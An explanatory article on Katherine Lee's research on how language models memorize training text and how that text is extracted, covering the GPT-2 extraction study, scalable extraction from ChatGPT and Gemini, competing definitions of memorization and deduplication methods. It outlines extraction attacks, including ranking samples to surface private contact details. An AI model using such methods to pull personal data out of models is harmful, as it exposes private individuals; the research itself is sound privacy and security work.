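# Katherine Lee's research on memorization in language and generative models

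## Katherine Lee and the extraction of training text from language models

Katherine Lee is a machine-learning researcher who studies how much of their training text language models retain and how much of it others can extract. Lee says she worked at Google Brain from 2017 to 2023 and at Google DeepMind from 2023 to 2025, and is now at OpenAI. She also runs the GenLaw Center, which deals with generative AI and law. At Google she co-authored T5 with eight others. T5 is a language model that treats every task, from translation to summarizing, as turning one piece of text into another. While working in industry, she also did doctoral work at Cornell, and an undated Silicon Flatirons biography, *Katherine Lee*, lists her as a PhD candidate there. By February 2024, her title at DeepMind was team lead for "Attack GenAI", according to *A Case Study* (Lee, 2024).

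Lee did nearly all of this research with co-authors, often including Nicholas Carlini, Daphne Ippolito, Matthew Jagielski and Florian Tramèr. It began in 2020 with a simple demonstration on one model. Three years later, the group repeated the exercise on more than a dozen models and recovered several orders of magnitude more training text.

### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

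Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, to make the passages in the training data more probable. It does this by lowering the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the product above. Learning English and learning a particular web page both lower the loss, and the procedure does not distinguish between them.

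To generate text, a program has to choose each token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Random sampling draws the next token in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to many different texts, and a single draw can lead away from a passage that the model would otherwise have completed. To test a particular training passage, researchers split it in two, prompt the model with the first part (the prefix), and check whether it continues with the second (the suffix).

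In this literature, a model has memorized a piece of training data when its weights encode information about that specific text, which leads the model to give it unusually high probability. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that the weights hold statistical relationships learned from the training data, and that when text is memorized, these are strong enough that the model could generate the original. The weights do not store passages the way a database does. Extraction means getting the model to generate the memorized text. A passage can be memorized but not yet extracted if nobody has found the right prompt.

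*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which changing the prompt affected how much of pi GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released, could reproduce. Under greedy decoding, GPT-2 correctly gave the first 25 digits when prompted with "3.14159" and the first 799 when prompted with "pi is 3.14159", using the same weights both times.

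### The GPT-2 study of 2020

In 2020 the usual way to judge whether a model had memorized its data was to look for overfitting, which means that the model's loss is much lower on its training data than on text it has not seen. Developers trained large language models on enormous collections of text, often in a single pass, and the models' loss was nearly the same on training text and unseen text. Many people inferred that such models did not memorize individual documents to any degree that mattered; Carlini and colleagues quote the view that copying from any one work would be "at most, *de minimis*", too slight to count. GPT-2 seemed to fit the pattern, since its training loss was only about 10% below its loss on unseen text, even though OpenAI had trained it for about twelve passes over 40 gigabytes of web text.

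Carlini, Lee and their coauthors tested the inference directly by generating three sets of 200,000 samples from GPT-2, each 256 tokens long. For the first set, they gave the model no starting text. For the second, they also gave it no starting text, but raised the temperature over the first twenty tokens before returning it to normal. A higher temperature flattens the model's probabilities for the next token, so these samples began in more varied ways. For the third set, they started each sample with five to ten tokens from web pages they had collected separately.

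Nobody can check 600,000 samples by hand, so the team needed a way to pick out the probable copies. An obvious candidate was perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log Pr(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Low perplexity means that the model gave the tokens in a text high probability on average. Low perplexity alone was a poor sign of memorization because GPT-2 also gives high probability to repeated phrases and to common material such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The team therefore compared GPT-2 with a reference model. If the reference model also gives a text high probability, the text is probably just easy to predict. If GPT-2 gives it a much higher probability than the reference model does, it was probably in GPT-2's training data.

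Two smaller versions of GPT-2 served as references, as did zlib, a file-compression program that shrinks repetitive text well and has no training data. Another measure compared a text's perplexity with its perplexity in lower case, since a memorized headline or error log depends on its exact capitalization. The last measure was the lowest perplexity in any stretch of 50 tokens, used to catch a copied passage in the middle of new text.

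The team combined three ways of generating text with six ways of ranking it, which made 18 combinations. They took 100 of the 1,000 top-ranked samples from each, for a total of 1,800 candidates. They searched the web for exact matches, and OpenAI then compared the candidates with the original training data. These checks identified 604 different memorized examples, about a third of the candidates. The best combination prompted the model with web snippets and ranked the samples using zlib compression, and 67 of its 100 candidates were training text. Ranking by perplexity alone yielded 9 in 100 among samples generated without a prompt and 3 in 100 among those generated at a raised temperature.

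Much of the recovered text was dull, such as news items, error logs and software licences. But 46 examples contained the names of individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. The team also recovered random strings of characters, which are evidence of memorization because no model could produce them by writing plausible English. One 87-character string appeared in only one training document, where it occurred ten times.

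A model that barely overfits can still contain this much training text because the loss that people had been watching is an average over the whole dataset, and memorization is very uneven. Suppose a model predicts one document in ten thousand perfectly and the rest no better than unseen text. If the documents are alike in length and difficulty, its average training loss falls by only a hundredth of one per cent. No one would notice that on a chart, yet in a collection of ten million documents, the model could reproduce a thousand of them. A small gap between training and test loss is therefore good evidence about the typical document but very little evidence about the worst cases, which matter for privacy when they contain details such as telephone numbers.

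The study also included a natural experiment. One training document contained a long list of Reddit links, some repeated hundreds of times. The team prompted GPT-2 with the shared beginning of these links and drew 10,000 continuations. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), produced every link they examined that occurred 33 times or more, while the smallest version produced none of them.

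The total of 604 came from only 1,800 samples, and the team called the resulting rate an extremely loose lower bound on how much GPT-2 had memorized. As context for the number, Carlini has since said that the paper was about privacy and that no one had previously shown a model outputting large amounts of its training data. Lee's recorded contributions to the study were preparing the figures and writing and editing the text.

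### Checking by machine

Better estimates required a faster way to check whether model output came from the training data. By 2023, the available figures were orders of magnitude apart. According to *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), the 2020 attack had verifiably recovered about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data, whereas tests that prompted models with true training prefixes suggested that many models had memorized roughly 1% of theirs. Outsiders, who have no training prefixes, may have been prompting badly, or they may have been getting plenty of training text without being able to recognize it. Lee was senior author of this study and organized the project with Carlini.

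To decide between the two explanations, Nasr and colleagues kept the earlier style of prompting but changed how they checked the output. They had each model continue random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and collected a billion tokens of output per model. They began with nine open models, whose developers had published both the weights and the training data. This let them check the output against a sorted index of each training set, where any string can be found quickly, instead of searching the web. Lee had already used the same kind of index to find duplicates in training data.

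Short phrases recur in many texts, so automatic lookup needs a rule for what counts as a match. The team compared news articles newer than RedPajama, one of the largest public training datasets, with the text in that dataset. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens. They doubled that figure for safety and counted only verbatim matches of at least 50 tokens. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the later published version of the study, equates 50 tokens with about 38 words. The team also excluded matches containing little information, such as runs of blank space or lists of numbers. They acknowledge that the exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Changing it changes the totals, but the models that had memorized more at 50 tokens also had memorized more when the team tried thresholds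 of 40 and 100.

The table gives results for seven of the nine models. The other two are versions of Pythia trained on deduplicated data, and their results are broadly similar.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Share of output tokens in a match | Unique 50-token passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 | 0.160% | 365,479 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 | 0.236% | 444,948 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0.220% | 591,475 |
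| Pythia | 1.4 | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| Pythia | 6.9 | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| RedPajama | 3 | 0.772% | 1,596,928 |
| RedPajama | 7 | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |

These numbers are far larger than the roughly 600 examples extracted from GPT-2, though the team used essentially the same prompts. So the second explanation was mostly right, and the earlier attacks had worked far better than anyone could verify at the time.

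The last two columns measure different things. The share of output indicates how often a user or a company will find memorized text in what the model writes. Estimating how much of the training data is at risk requires the number of unique passages, since a model that printed one software licence a thousand times would have a high share but would have revealed only one document. The two measures can rank models differently. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo has a slightly lower share than the 2.7-billion one but yields a third more unique passages. Nasr and colleagues point to a starker case in the 2025 version. The larger RedPajama model outputs nearly twice as much memorized text as the largest LLaMA model they tested, but LLaMA's output contains slightly more unique passages.

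The unique count also has a weakness, because it keeps growing as the model generates more text. With 500 times as much output, the team extracted over 30 million unique passages from the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model was ahead of GPT-Neo in the table but fell behind once the sample was large enough.

One way to estimate the eventual total from a small sample is to adapt a method ecologists use to count fish. They mark N fish, later catch K, find that L of those are marked, and estimate the population as NK/L. This assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but a few memorized passages turn up constantly, which makes the total look smaller than it is. The team therefore used the Good–Turing method, which estimates from the frequencies so far how likely the next passage is to be new. From GPT-Neo's first billion tokens, even this method gave a total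 of only about 3.6 million passages, roughly a ninth of what the longer run found. Such estimates are best taken as minimums.

### Models with unpublished training data

Most commercial models have no public training set to search, so the team built a substitute by merging four large public collections of web text into one of nine terabytes. They reasoned that a long verbatim match with web text is very unlikely to be chance. This method misses any training text that isn't in the merged collection. When the team searched the web by hand for 494 ChatGPT outputs, they found 150 of them, compared with 70 in the collection.

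In ordinary tests, ChatGPT seemed to leak almost no training text, and only 0.02% of its output tokens were part of a match. The team then used a different kind of prompt and recovered more than 10,000 training examples for about $200.

The team reported the flaw to OpenAI on August 30, 2023, and waited 90 days before publishing. In the 2025 version, Nasr and colleagues reported extracting 27,171 unique examples from ChatGPT at the same cost, and 23 from Google's Gemini. They also reconstructed specific documents, including news articles and books, whereas the earlier work had recovered whatever text the model happened to produce. These results cover the versions of ChatGPT in service in late 2023 and early 2024 and the later Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attack behind the first ChatGPT result no longer works.

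Other researchers have since studied the memorization of whole books. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) found that some models with downloadable weights have memorized entire books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that extraction remains a risk in commercial systems despite their safeguards.

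## How memorization is defined and measured

Lee and her co-authors have used five definitions of memorization since 2020. A passage can count as memorized under one definition but not another, so a figure for how much a model has memorized is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

| Definition | Question it answers | Who supplies the prompt | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-eidetic memorization (2020) | Can the model produce a text that appears in at most k training documents? | The tester, using short prompts | Generating many samples and tracing them to the training data |
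| Counterfactual memorization (2021) | How much worse would models predict this document if they had not trained on it? | Nobody; the models predict the document token by token | Training hundreds of models |
| Discoverable extraction (2022) | Does the model continue a true training prefix with the true suffix? | The training data | One generation per passage |
| Extractable memorization (2023) | Can someone without the training data make the model produce the text? | That person, using any prompt | Generating a huge amount of text and checking it against an index |
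| Probabilistic extraction (2024) | How many tries does it take to get the text with a given chance? | The training data | One pass through the model per passage |

### Rare text

In the GPT-2 study, Carlini and colleagues needed to distinguish memorizing particular documents from learning ordinary knowledge. GPT-2 continues "My address is 1 Main Street, San Francisco CA" with "94107", a correct zip code for the city. The model has memorized the zip code in some sense, but probably from many pages, and repeating it doesn't violate anyone's privacy.

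They call a string extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation, and k-eidetic memorized if it also appears in at most k training documents. Smaller values of k are more worrying. Because the definition counts documents, not occurrences, an 87-character string that appeared ten times on a single page in GPT-2's training data has k = 1.

In a footnote, Carlini and colleagues pointed out a loophole in the definition. Many models will follow the prompt "Repeat the following sentence", which makes any string extractable. Banning that wording does not help much, since a tester could instead ask the model to put a sentence into lower case. The team kept its prompts short. The problem of prompts that give away the answer came up again in 2026.

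### What one document changes

A different approach is to ask what the model would have done without the document. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, which Lee co-wrote, defined the score of a document x as:

mem(x) = (mean accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (mean accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Accuracy here is the share of tokens in x that a model ranks as most likely, given the true tokens before them. A score of 0.5 means including x in the training data raised accuracy on x by 50 percentage points.

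Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each with about 112 million parameters, for each of three datasets (news articles, web pages and Wikipedia). Each model was trained on a random 25% of about two million documents, so any one document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from the other 300. The same 400 models could therefore be used to score every document. Comparing one model trained with a document to one trained without it would be unreliable, because two training runs differ by chance, and every document would need its own pair of models. The document rankings from separate groups of models already agreed closely with 96 models per group.

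Unusual text scored highest. A press notice entirely in capitals scored 0.65, and a recipe and a page mixing English with Arabic each scored about 0.58. News reports of specific events scored in the middle, such as 0.28 for one about a Texas school that withdrew a student's suspension. Automatically generated notices about stock options, which differ only in the company and the prices, scored about 0.04.

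Widely copied text gets a low counterfactual score because models trained without one copy still see nearly all of its text in the others. Among about 38,000 news documents with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between the score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39. Extraction tests show the opposite pattern, because models reproduce repeated text more readily. A famous speech copied on thousands of websites could be extractable word for word and still have a counterfactual score near zero, so a low score is no evidence that a text is safe from extraction. The hardest texts also score low, because the models could not learn them even when trained on them.

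Zhang and colleagues also used the same 400 models to measure how much one training document influences the prediction of another text, by replacing x with a second document in both halves of the formula. The pairs with the highest influence were almost identical articles, and pairs with intermediate influence were often reports of the same event that shared whole paragraphs.

The models trained for 60 passes over their data and began to overfit after about five, so their absolute scores are probably a poor guide to those of a large model trained for one pass. Repeating the work on such a model would mean training it hundreds of times, so in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues chose a test that needs only one model.

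### Prompting with the training data

"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" counts a string as extractable if the model, prompted with the text that precedes it in the training data, reproduces it exactly under greedy decoding. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. Later papers call this discoverable extraction or discoverable memorization.

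Carlini and colleagues estimated that testing every sequence in GPT-Neo's 800 gigabytes of training text for memorization would take one graphics processor more than 30 years. Testing a random sample of 50,000 sequences takes a few hours and gives a good estimate of the overall rate.

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues defined a training example as extractably memorized if an adversary without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. They described discoverable memorization, which is tested with prefixes from the training data, as an upper bound on what such attacks could recover. That bound is a reasonable rough guide but not a strict limit, because a greedy test makes only one attempt at each passage.

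### Counting the tries

Most people who use a language model get random sampling instead of greedy decoding, and they can ask again if they dislike the answer. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024), which Lee also co-wrote, replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability.

Let p_z be the chance that the model produces the true suffix in one try. The chance that it fails is 1 − p_z, and the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p_z)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success in n tries is therefore 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ. For this to be at least p:

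1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≥ p

(1 − p_z)ⁿ ≤ 1 − p

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

The inequality reverses in the last step because log(1 − p_z) is negative. A passage that meets the condition is (n, p)-discoverably extractable. A single pass through the model gives the probability of each token in the true suffix, and multiplying these gives p_z, so testing the condition doesn't require generating n samples. Hayes and colleagues checked this on 250 passages by generating 1,000 samples for each, and the observed frequencies matched the formula.

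One passage tested on Pythia 12B shows what greedy decoding can miss. The model ranked the true token first for the first 36 tokens of the suffix. The next true token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and never returned to the passage. If the model had been given the true token there, it would have ranked every later true token first. When each token is instead drawn at random from the 40 most probable, the model produces the whole 50-token suffix 16.2% of the time. A user would need about six tries on average to get it once. For a 90% chance of getting it at least once, 14 tries are enough, since log(0.1) / log(0.838) is just over 13.

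Hayes and colleagues then tested 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a collection of company correspondence in the training data of both Pythia and GPT-Neo. The maximum in the table is the rate with unlimited tries. It stays well below 100% because the program picks only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so it can never produce many of the passages.

| Model | Greedy rate | Maximum rate |
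|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The two measures can also rank models differently. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but when Hayes and colleagues used the probabilistic measure, GPT-Neo had the higher rate for every number of tries. A developer who ran only the greedy test would have misjudged which model was riskier.

Greedy tests can also overstate the risk. If a passage counts as extracted only when the user has at least an even chance of seeing it, Pythia 2.8B needs more than 17 tries per passage to reach its greedy rate of 1.3%. If the required chance is 99.9%, it needs more than 169. Someone who asks once or twice will therefore see less training text than the greedy rate suggests, while an attacker who tries many times will see more. Hayes and colleagues deliberately recommend no standard values of n and p. A one-in-ten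 chance of leaking a common phrase hardly matters, but the same chance of leaking a credit card number might matter, especially because a thief can check the number elsewhere.

With enough tries, a model might produce a passage it had never seen. To test for this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same measurement on 10,000 emails from a 2007 spam-filtering dataset that was not in the training data. Pythia 2.8B had at least a 90% chance of producing the text within 500,000 tries for 0.3% of the unseen emails, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. This gap is good evidence that most of the matches at this level came from memorization. It is weaker evidence for the 9.04% maximum, which takes even more tries to reach. Spam and office correspondence also differ, and one may be easier to predict than the other.

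### Whether output proves memorization

This research has included some check of this kind for years. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompts they had taken from GPT-Neo's training data. GPT-2, which had trained on a different dataset, completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Both figures are high because the team deliberately chose many repeated passages. In 2025, two groups argued that output was weaker evidence of memorization than such checks suggested.

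In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete when given the first half. They deleted these passages from the training data and trained again. The new models still completed about 40% of them. When the team also deleted text that only partly overlapped with the passages, the figure fell to about 1%.

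The team attributes the 40% to two causes. Many of the deleted passages had near-duplicates that stayed in the data, or survived there in shorter pieces, and others followed a pattern that any competent model could continue, such as counting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with the open model OLMo-2-1B and found that the passages a model completes are especially often software licences and other boilerplate, which tends to exist in many slightly different copies.

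Liu and colleagues also built training sets that shared no long run of tokens with a chosen text, and used them to make a model complete that text word for word. They succeeded with six texts. Building such a dataset requires having the text, so this is unlikely to happen by accident. But it matters to anyone who wants to prove that a model never trained on a text, because searching the dataset for exact matches would find nothing. Liu and colleagues challenge the use of exact matches to define what is "in" a dataset, though they still found that completion and presence in the training data mostly go together.

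In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) objected more broadly that producing a string does not prove that a model memorized it, since a model that can add will give the right answer to a sum it has never seen. They trained models on deduplicated web text and compared extraction from the training data with extraction from unseen text. With very small training sets, the models could complete every training passage from a 32-token prefix. As the training set grew, the extraction rate for training passages fell until it almost exactly matched the rate for unseen text. They concluded that at this point generalization explained all the successful extraction.

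"How Much Do Language Models Memorize?" proposes measuring memorization as the number of bits a trained model saves in encoding a text, beyond what a reference model of the language already saves. By this measure, GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Their extraction result holds for carefully deduplicated data and for the average passage. Real web data contains a lot of repetition, and the passages that matter for privacy are rarely average, so the result does not show that large commercial models don't memorize.

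### Comparing with unseen text

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) replied to both papers in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, arguing that neither Liu's nor Morris's team removed near-duplicates of training text from the passages they treated as unseen. This is a strong objection to the 40% figure, and Liu and colleagues had largely raised it themselves. It applies less clearly to Morris and colleagues, who ran an extra round of deduplication after noticing that 1–2% of their passages became duplicates when cut to 64 tokens. Lee is not an author of the reply, but several of her regular collaborators are, and the group thanks her for comments.

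In the more useful part of their reply, Cooper and colleagues run every extraction test twice, once on training text and once on matched text that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training cutoff. A score on training text counts as evidence of memorization only if it is higher than the score on unseen text. This comparison also deals with the old "repeat this sentence" loophole. An instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B repeated 70.1% of training passages on request and 70.6% of unseen ones, so its success is not evidence of memorization.

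To set the threshold, a researcher first decides how often it is acceptable to call an unseen passage memorized. If that rate is 0.1% and there are 5,000 unseen passages for comparison, the threshold is their fifth-highest score. A new passage that was also unseen and of the same kind would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing in the top five is 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. This guarantee depends on the comparison passages being unseen and similar to the new one. A passage below the threshold may still be memorized, since another prompt might lead the model to reproduce it.

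Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the training data ends. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and used greedy decoding. It reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the 2024 passages, which count as false positives. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to contain training text.

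Short suffixes give more matches but weaker evidence. When the team scored the passages by probability and allowed about 0.1% false positives, a 10-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, while a 50-token suffix needed only about 0.000009. After subtracting the false positives, the team could show memorization for 2.64% of the passages using long suffixes and 1.06% using short ones.

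### The dispute over five-word matches

The usual minimum in this field is a match of 50 tokens, but estimates of how many words that is differ. Carlini and colleagues put it at 25 words in GPT-Neo's training data, while Cooper and colleagues put it at about 37. This is probably because GPT-Neo's data includes a lot of source code, which breaks into many short tokens, whereas ordinary English prose has roughly three words to every four tokens.

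*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuned commercial models (models given extra training on a chosen set of texts), counts matches as short as five words, far shorter than 50 tokens. It reports that such models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this measurement is invalid. For the 85–90% figure, the researchers generated 100 outputs for every excerpt of a book and counted each run of five or more words that matched any part of the book. Their prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, which could supply names and phrases for the model to reassemble.

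The researchers had anticipated part of this. They removed runs of five words that also appeared in the prompt, and they compared their results with those from models fine-tuned on synthetic stories, which they interpreted as showing almost no extraction. Cooper replies that one of those models still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, and that the team never tried the procedure on books published after the models were trained. Cooper is not neutral, having helped write several of the papers behind the 50-token minimum, but the missing comparison is still a gap. Five words of prose is about seven tokens, even shorter than the suffixes that produced so many false matches with OLMo 2. No one knows how much of the 85–90% is false, but Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine.

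### Memorized but out of reach

Matched comparisons can also reveal memorization that no one could extract in practice. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open-weight model, on books from its training data and compared each with a later book by the same author. They compared *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, after removing the later book's quotations from Edgar Allan Poe because the model had almost certainly seen them. Each book's threshold was the highest probability the model gave to any remaining 50-token suffix in the comparison book, which ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ across comparison books. They counted any suffix in the older book above that threshold as memorized. Because each threshold is based on only one comparison book, the method doesn't guarantee a particular false-positive rate.

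By this standard the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries to produce with 95% confidence, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries a second. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose that "extractable memorization" require both a score above the threshold and near certainty of producing the text within a realistic number of tries. With a limit of 100,000 tries, the extractable share of the book falls to 12.3%.

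## Why models memorize and what reduces it

Language models mostly memorize text that appears many times in their training data, because training on each copy tends to make the passage more probable. Larger models memorize a passage from fewer copies. Removing duplicates therefore greatly reduces memorization, but it never catches all of them, and the other remedies are also incomplete.

### Finding repeated text

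Some dataset makers were already removing duplicates by 2021. The builders of C4, the web-text dataset used to train T5, had deleted paragraphs that exactly matched others. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) showed how much this had missed. One garbled 61-word sentence about wedding designs still appeared 61,036 times in C4. Lee and Ippolito were joint first authors. Lee trained the models and built the software that generated and evaluated their text, and Carlini wrote the code for finding exact repeats.

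C4 has about 360 million documents, far too many to compare every pair. The tool for exact repeats gets around this by sorting. It joins the whole dataset into one long string and lists every suffix, which is the text from a given position to the end. It then puts the suffixes in alphabetical order. For the word "banana", this gives:

| Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|
| a | 6 |
| ana | 4 |
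| anana | 2 |
| banana | 1 |
| na | 5 |
| nana | 3 |

The column of positions (6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3) is the suffix array. Sorting places suffixes that begin the same way next to each other. Here "ana" and "anana" are neighbors and share their first three letters, so "ana" occurs at positions 4 and 2. In a real dataset, the program goes down the list once and records every pair of neighbors that share at least their first 50 tokens. This takes time proportional to the size of the dataset, whereas comparing all pairs would take time proportional to its square. In C4, 7.18% of tokens belonged to a 50-token passage that occurred more than once, compared with 19.4% in RealNews, a collection of news articles.

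Exact matching misses many pages that websites generate from templates. C4 contains flight advertisements, for example, that differ only in the dates and the names of places. To find these, the team used MinHash, which compares whole documents. It treats each document as a set of five-token runs and estimates the Jaccard index of two sets A and B, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in either:

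J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A hash function turns each run into an effectively random number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each document. Every run in the two documents is equally likely to get the smallest number overall, and the documents' smallest numbers agree only if that run is in both. The chance that they agree is therefore J. Lee and colleagues gave each document a signature of 9,000 such numbers, in 450 groups of 20. Two documents become a possible match if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group, which has this probability:

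1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The formula separates similar documents sharply from dissimilar ones, giving a probability of 99.5% when J is 0.8 and 0.04% when J is 0.5. The team then compared the possible matches directly and kept those with an edit similarity above 0.8. Edit similarity is a score based on how many changes would turn one document into the other. About 3% of C4's documents had a near-duplicate, and one cluster contained 250,933 documents.

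### What deduplication changed

The team trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. They generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt and measured the share of tokens that belonged to a 50-token passage copied from the training data.

| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
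| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Exact repeats removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication reduced copying roughly tenfold without making the models worse at predicting new text. Their perplexity was about the same as the original model's on validation text with no near-duplicates, and the model trained without exact repeats did better than the original on Wikipedia text. The deduplicated models did worse only on validation text that had near-duplicates in the original training set, where the original model had an unfair advantage because it had already trained on nearly the same text. Deduplication also made the datasets up to 19% smaller and so cheaper to train on.

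Lee and colleagues point out that deleting repeated text could remove the credit to an author but leave the content, because text that credits an author often recurs across documents.

### Repetition, model size and prompt length

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues measured how memorization grows with repetition, using discoverable extraction on GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. A random sample of 50,000 passages would contain almost no heavily repeated ones, so the team chose 1,000 passages for each length and level of repetition, such as 6 to 8 copies or 724 to 861 copies. The resulting rates are useful for comparing models and passages, but they are much too high as estimates for ordinary training text.

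On this sample, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. The share also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of times a passage appeared in the training data. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of the passages when given a 50-token prompt and 65% when given a 450-token prompt. A longer prompt lets a tester find more of what the model has already memorized.

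Larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen, but this explains little of the effect of size. GPT-2, the comparison model trained on different data, completed few of these passages, and its larger versions did hardly any better than its smaller ones. The effect of size was weaker on an unweighted random sample. With prompts of 950 tokens, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 7% of passages and the smallest completed 4%.

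Model size is a good guide to memorization within a model family but a poor one between families. The 3-billion-parameter T5 memorized 3.5% of passages that occurred 100 times, compared with 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size, although T5 needed a different test because it learns by filling gaps in a text. Even the 66-billion-parameter version of OPT, a family of models from Meta, memorized less of GPT-Neo's training data than the smallest GPT-Neo did. OPT's developers had deduplicated their data and also used a different mix of sources, and Carlini and colleagues could not tell which mattered more.

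*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026), which covers newer models, including three generations of the open OLMo models, also reports that memorization rises almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, at rates that vary widely between model families. A larger model does not necessarily memorize more, however. In *Shared Path* (2025), a study of multilingual models, exact memorization rose from 0.32% to 1.56% between the 1.3-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of mGPT but fell in the largest mT5 model tested. Hayes and colleagues also found that, on source code, Pythia 6.9B had a lower extraction rate than Pythia 2.8B.

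These studies mostly examine existing models, which makes it hard to tell what causes memorization. A software licence, for example, might be memorized because it appears in many places or because it is formulaic and easy to predict. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training their own models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data, choosing at random how many copies of each to include, up to 256. Any systematic difference in memorization between texts with many copies and texts with few must then come from the number of copies.

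The 8-billion-parameter model memorized more at every level of repetition and began to show memorization after fewer copies. The number of copies needed also depends on how memorization is measured. When the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to lower its loss measurably, but verbatim reproduction became detectable only at 16. The same number of copies had a weaker effect in the larger training set, so memorization depends on how common a text is relative to the rest of the training data.

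These thresholds can't be assumed to be safe limits for much larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) extrapolates from models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might memorize a passage after two or three exposures. Three model sizes are a thin basis for extrapolating that far, but the direction of the trend agrees with the other evidence.

### What deduplication misses

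Carlini and colleagues also tested the models that Lee's team had trained on C4. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original dataset, removing exact repeats cut the memorized share from 3.6% to 1.2%. For passages with more than about 100 copies, deduplication made no difference. The researchers suspect that any method fast enough to deduplicate hundreds of gigabytes misses some copies, and that a passage with hundreds of copies has more chances to survive in slightly altered form.

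A model can learn a passage from altered copies almost as well as from exact ones. For *Mosaic Memory* (2024), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye wrote 100-token passages, inserted ten copies of each into books, and further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. They then measured how well the model's loss distinguished the inserted passages from similar ones the model had not seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 with ten exact copies and 0.59 with one. When they kept one copy exact and changed four tokens in each of the other nine, the score was 0.87, which preserved about nine-tenths of the benefit of exact repetition. Four evenly spaced changes are enough to get a copy past a filter that looks for exact 50-token matches.

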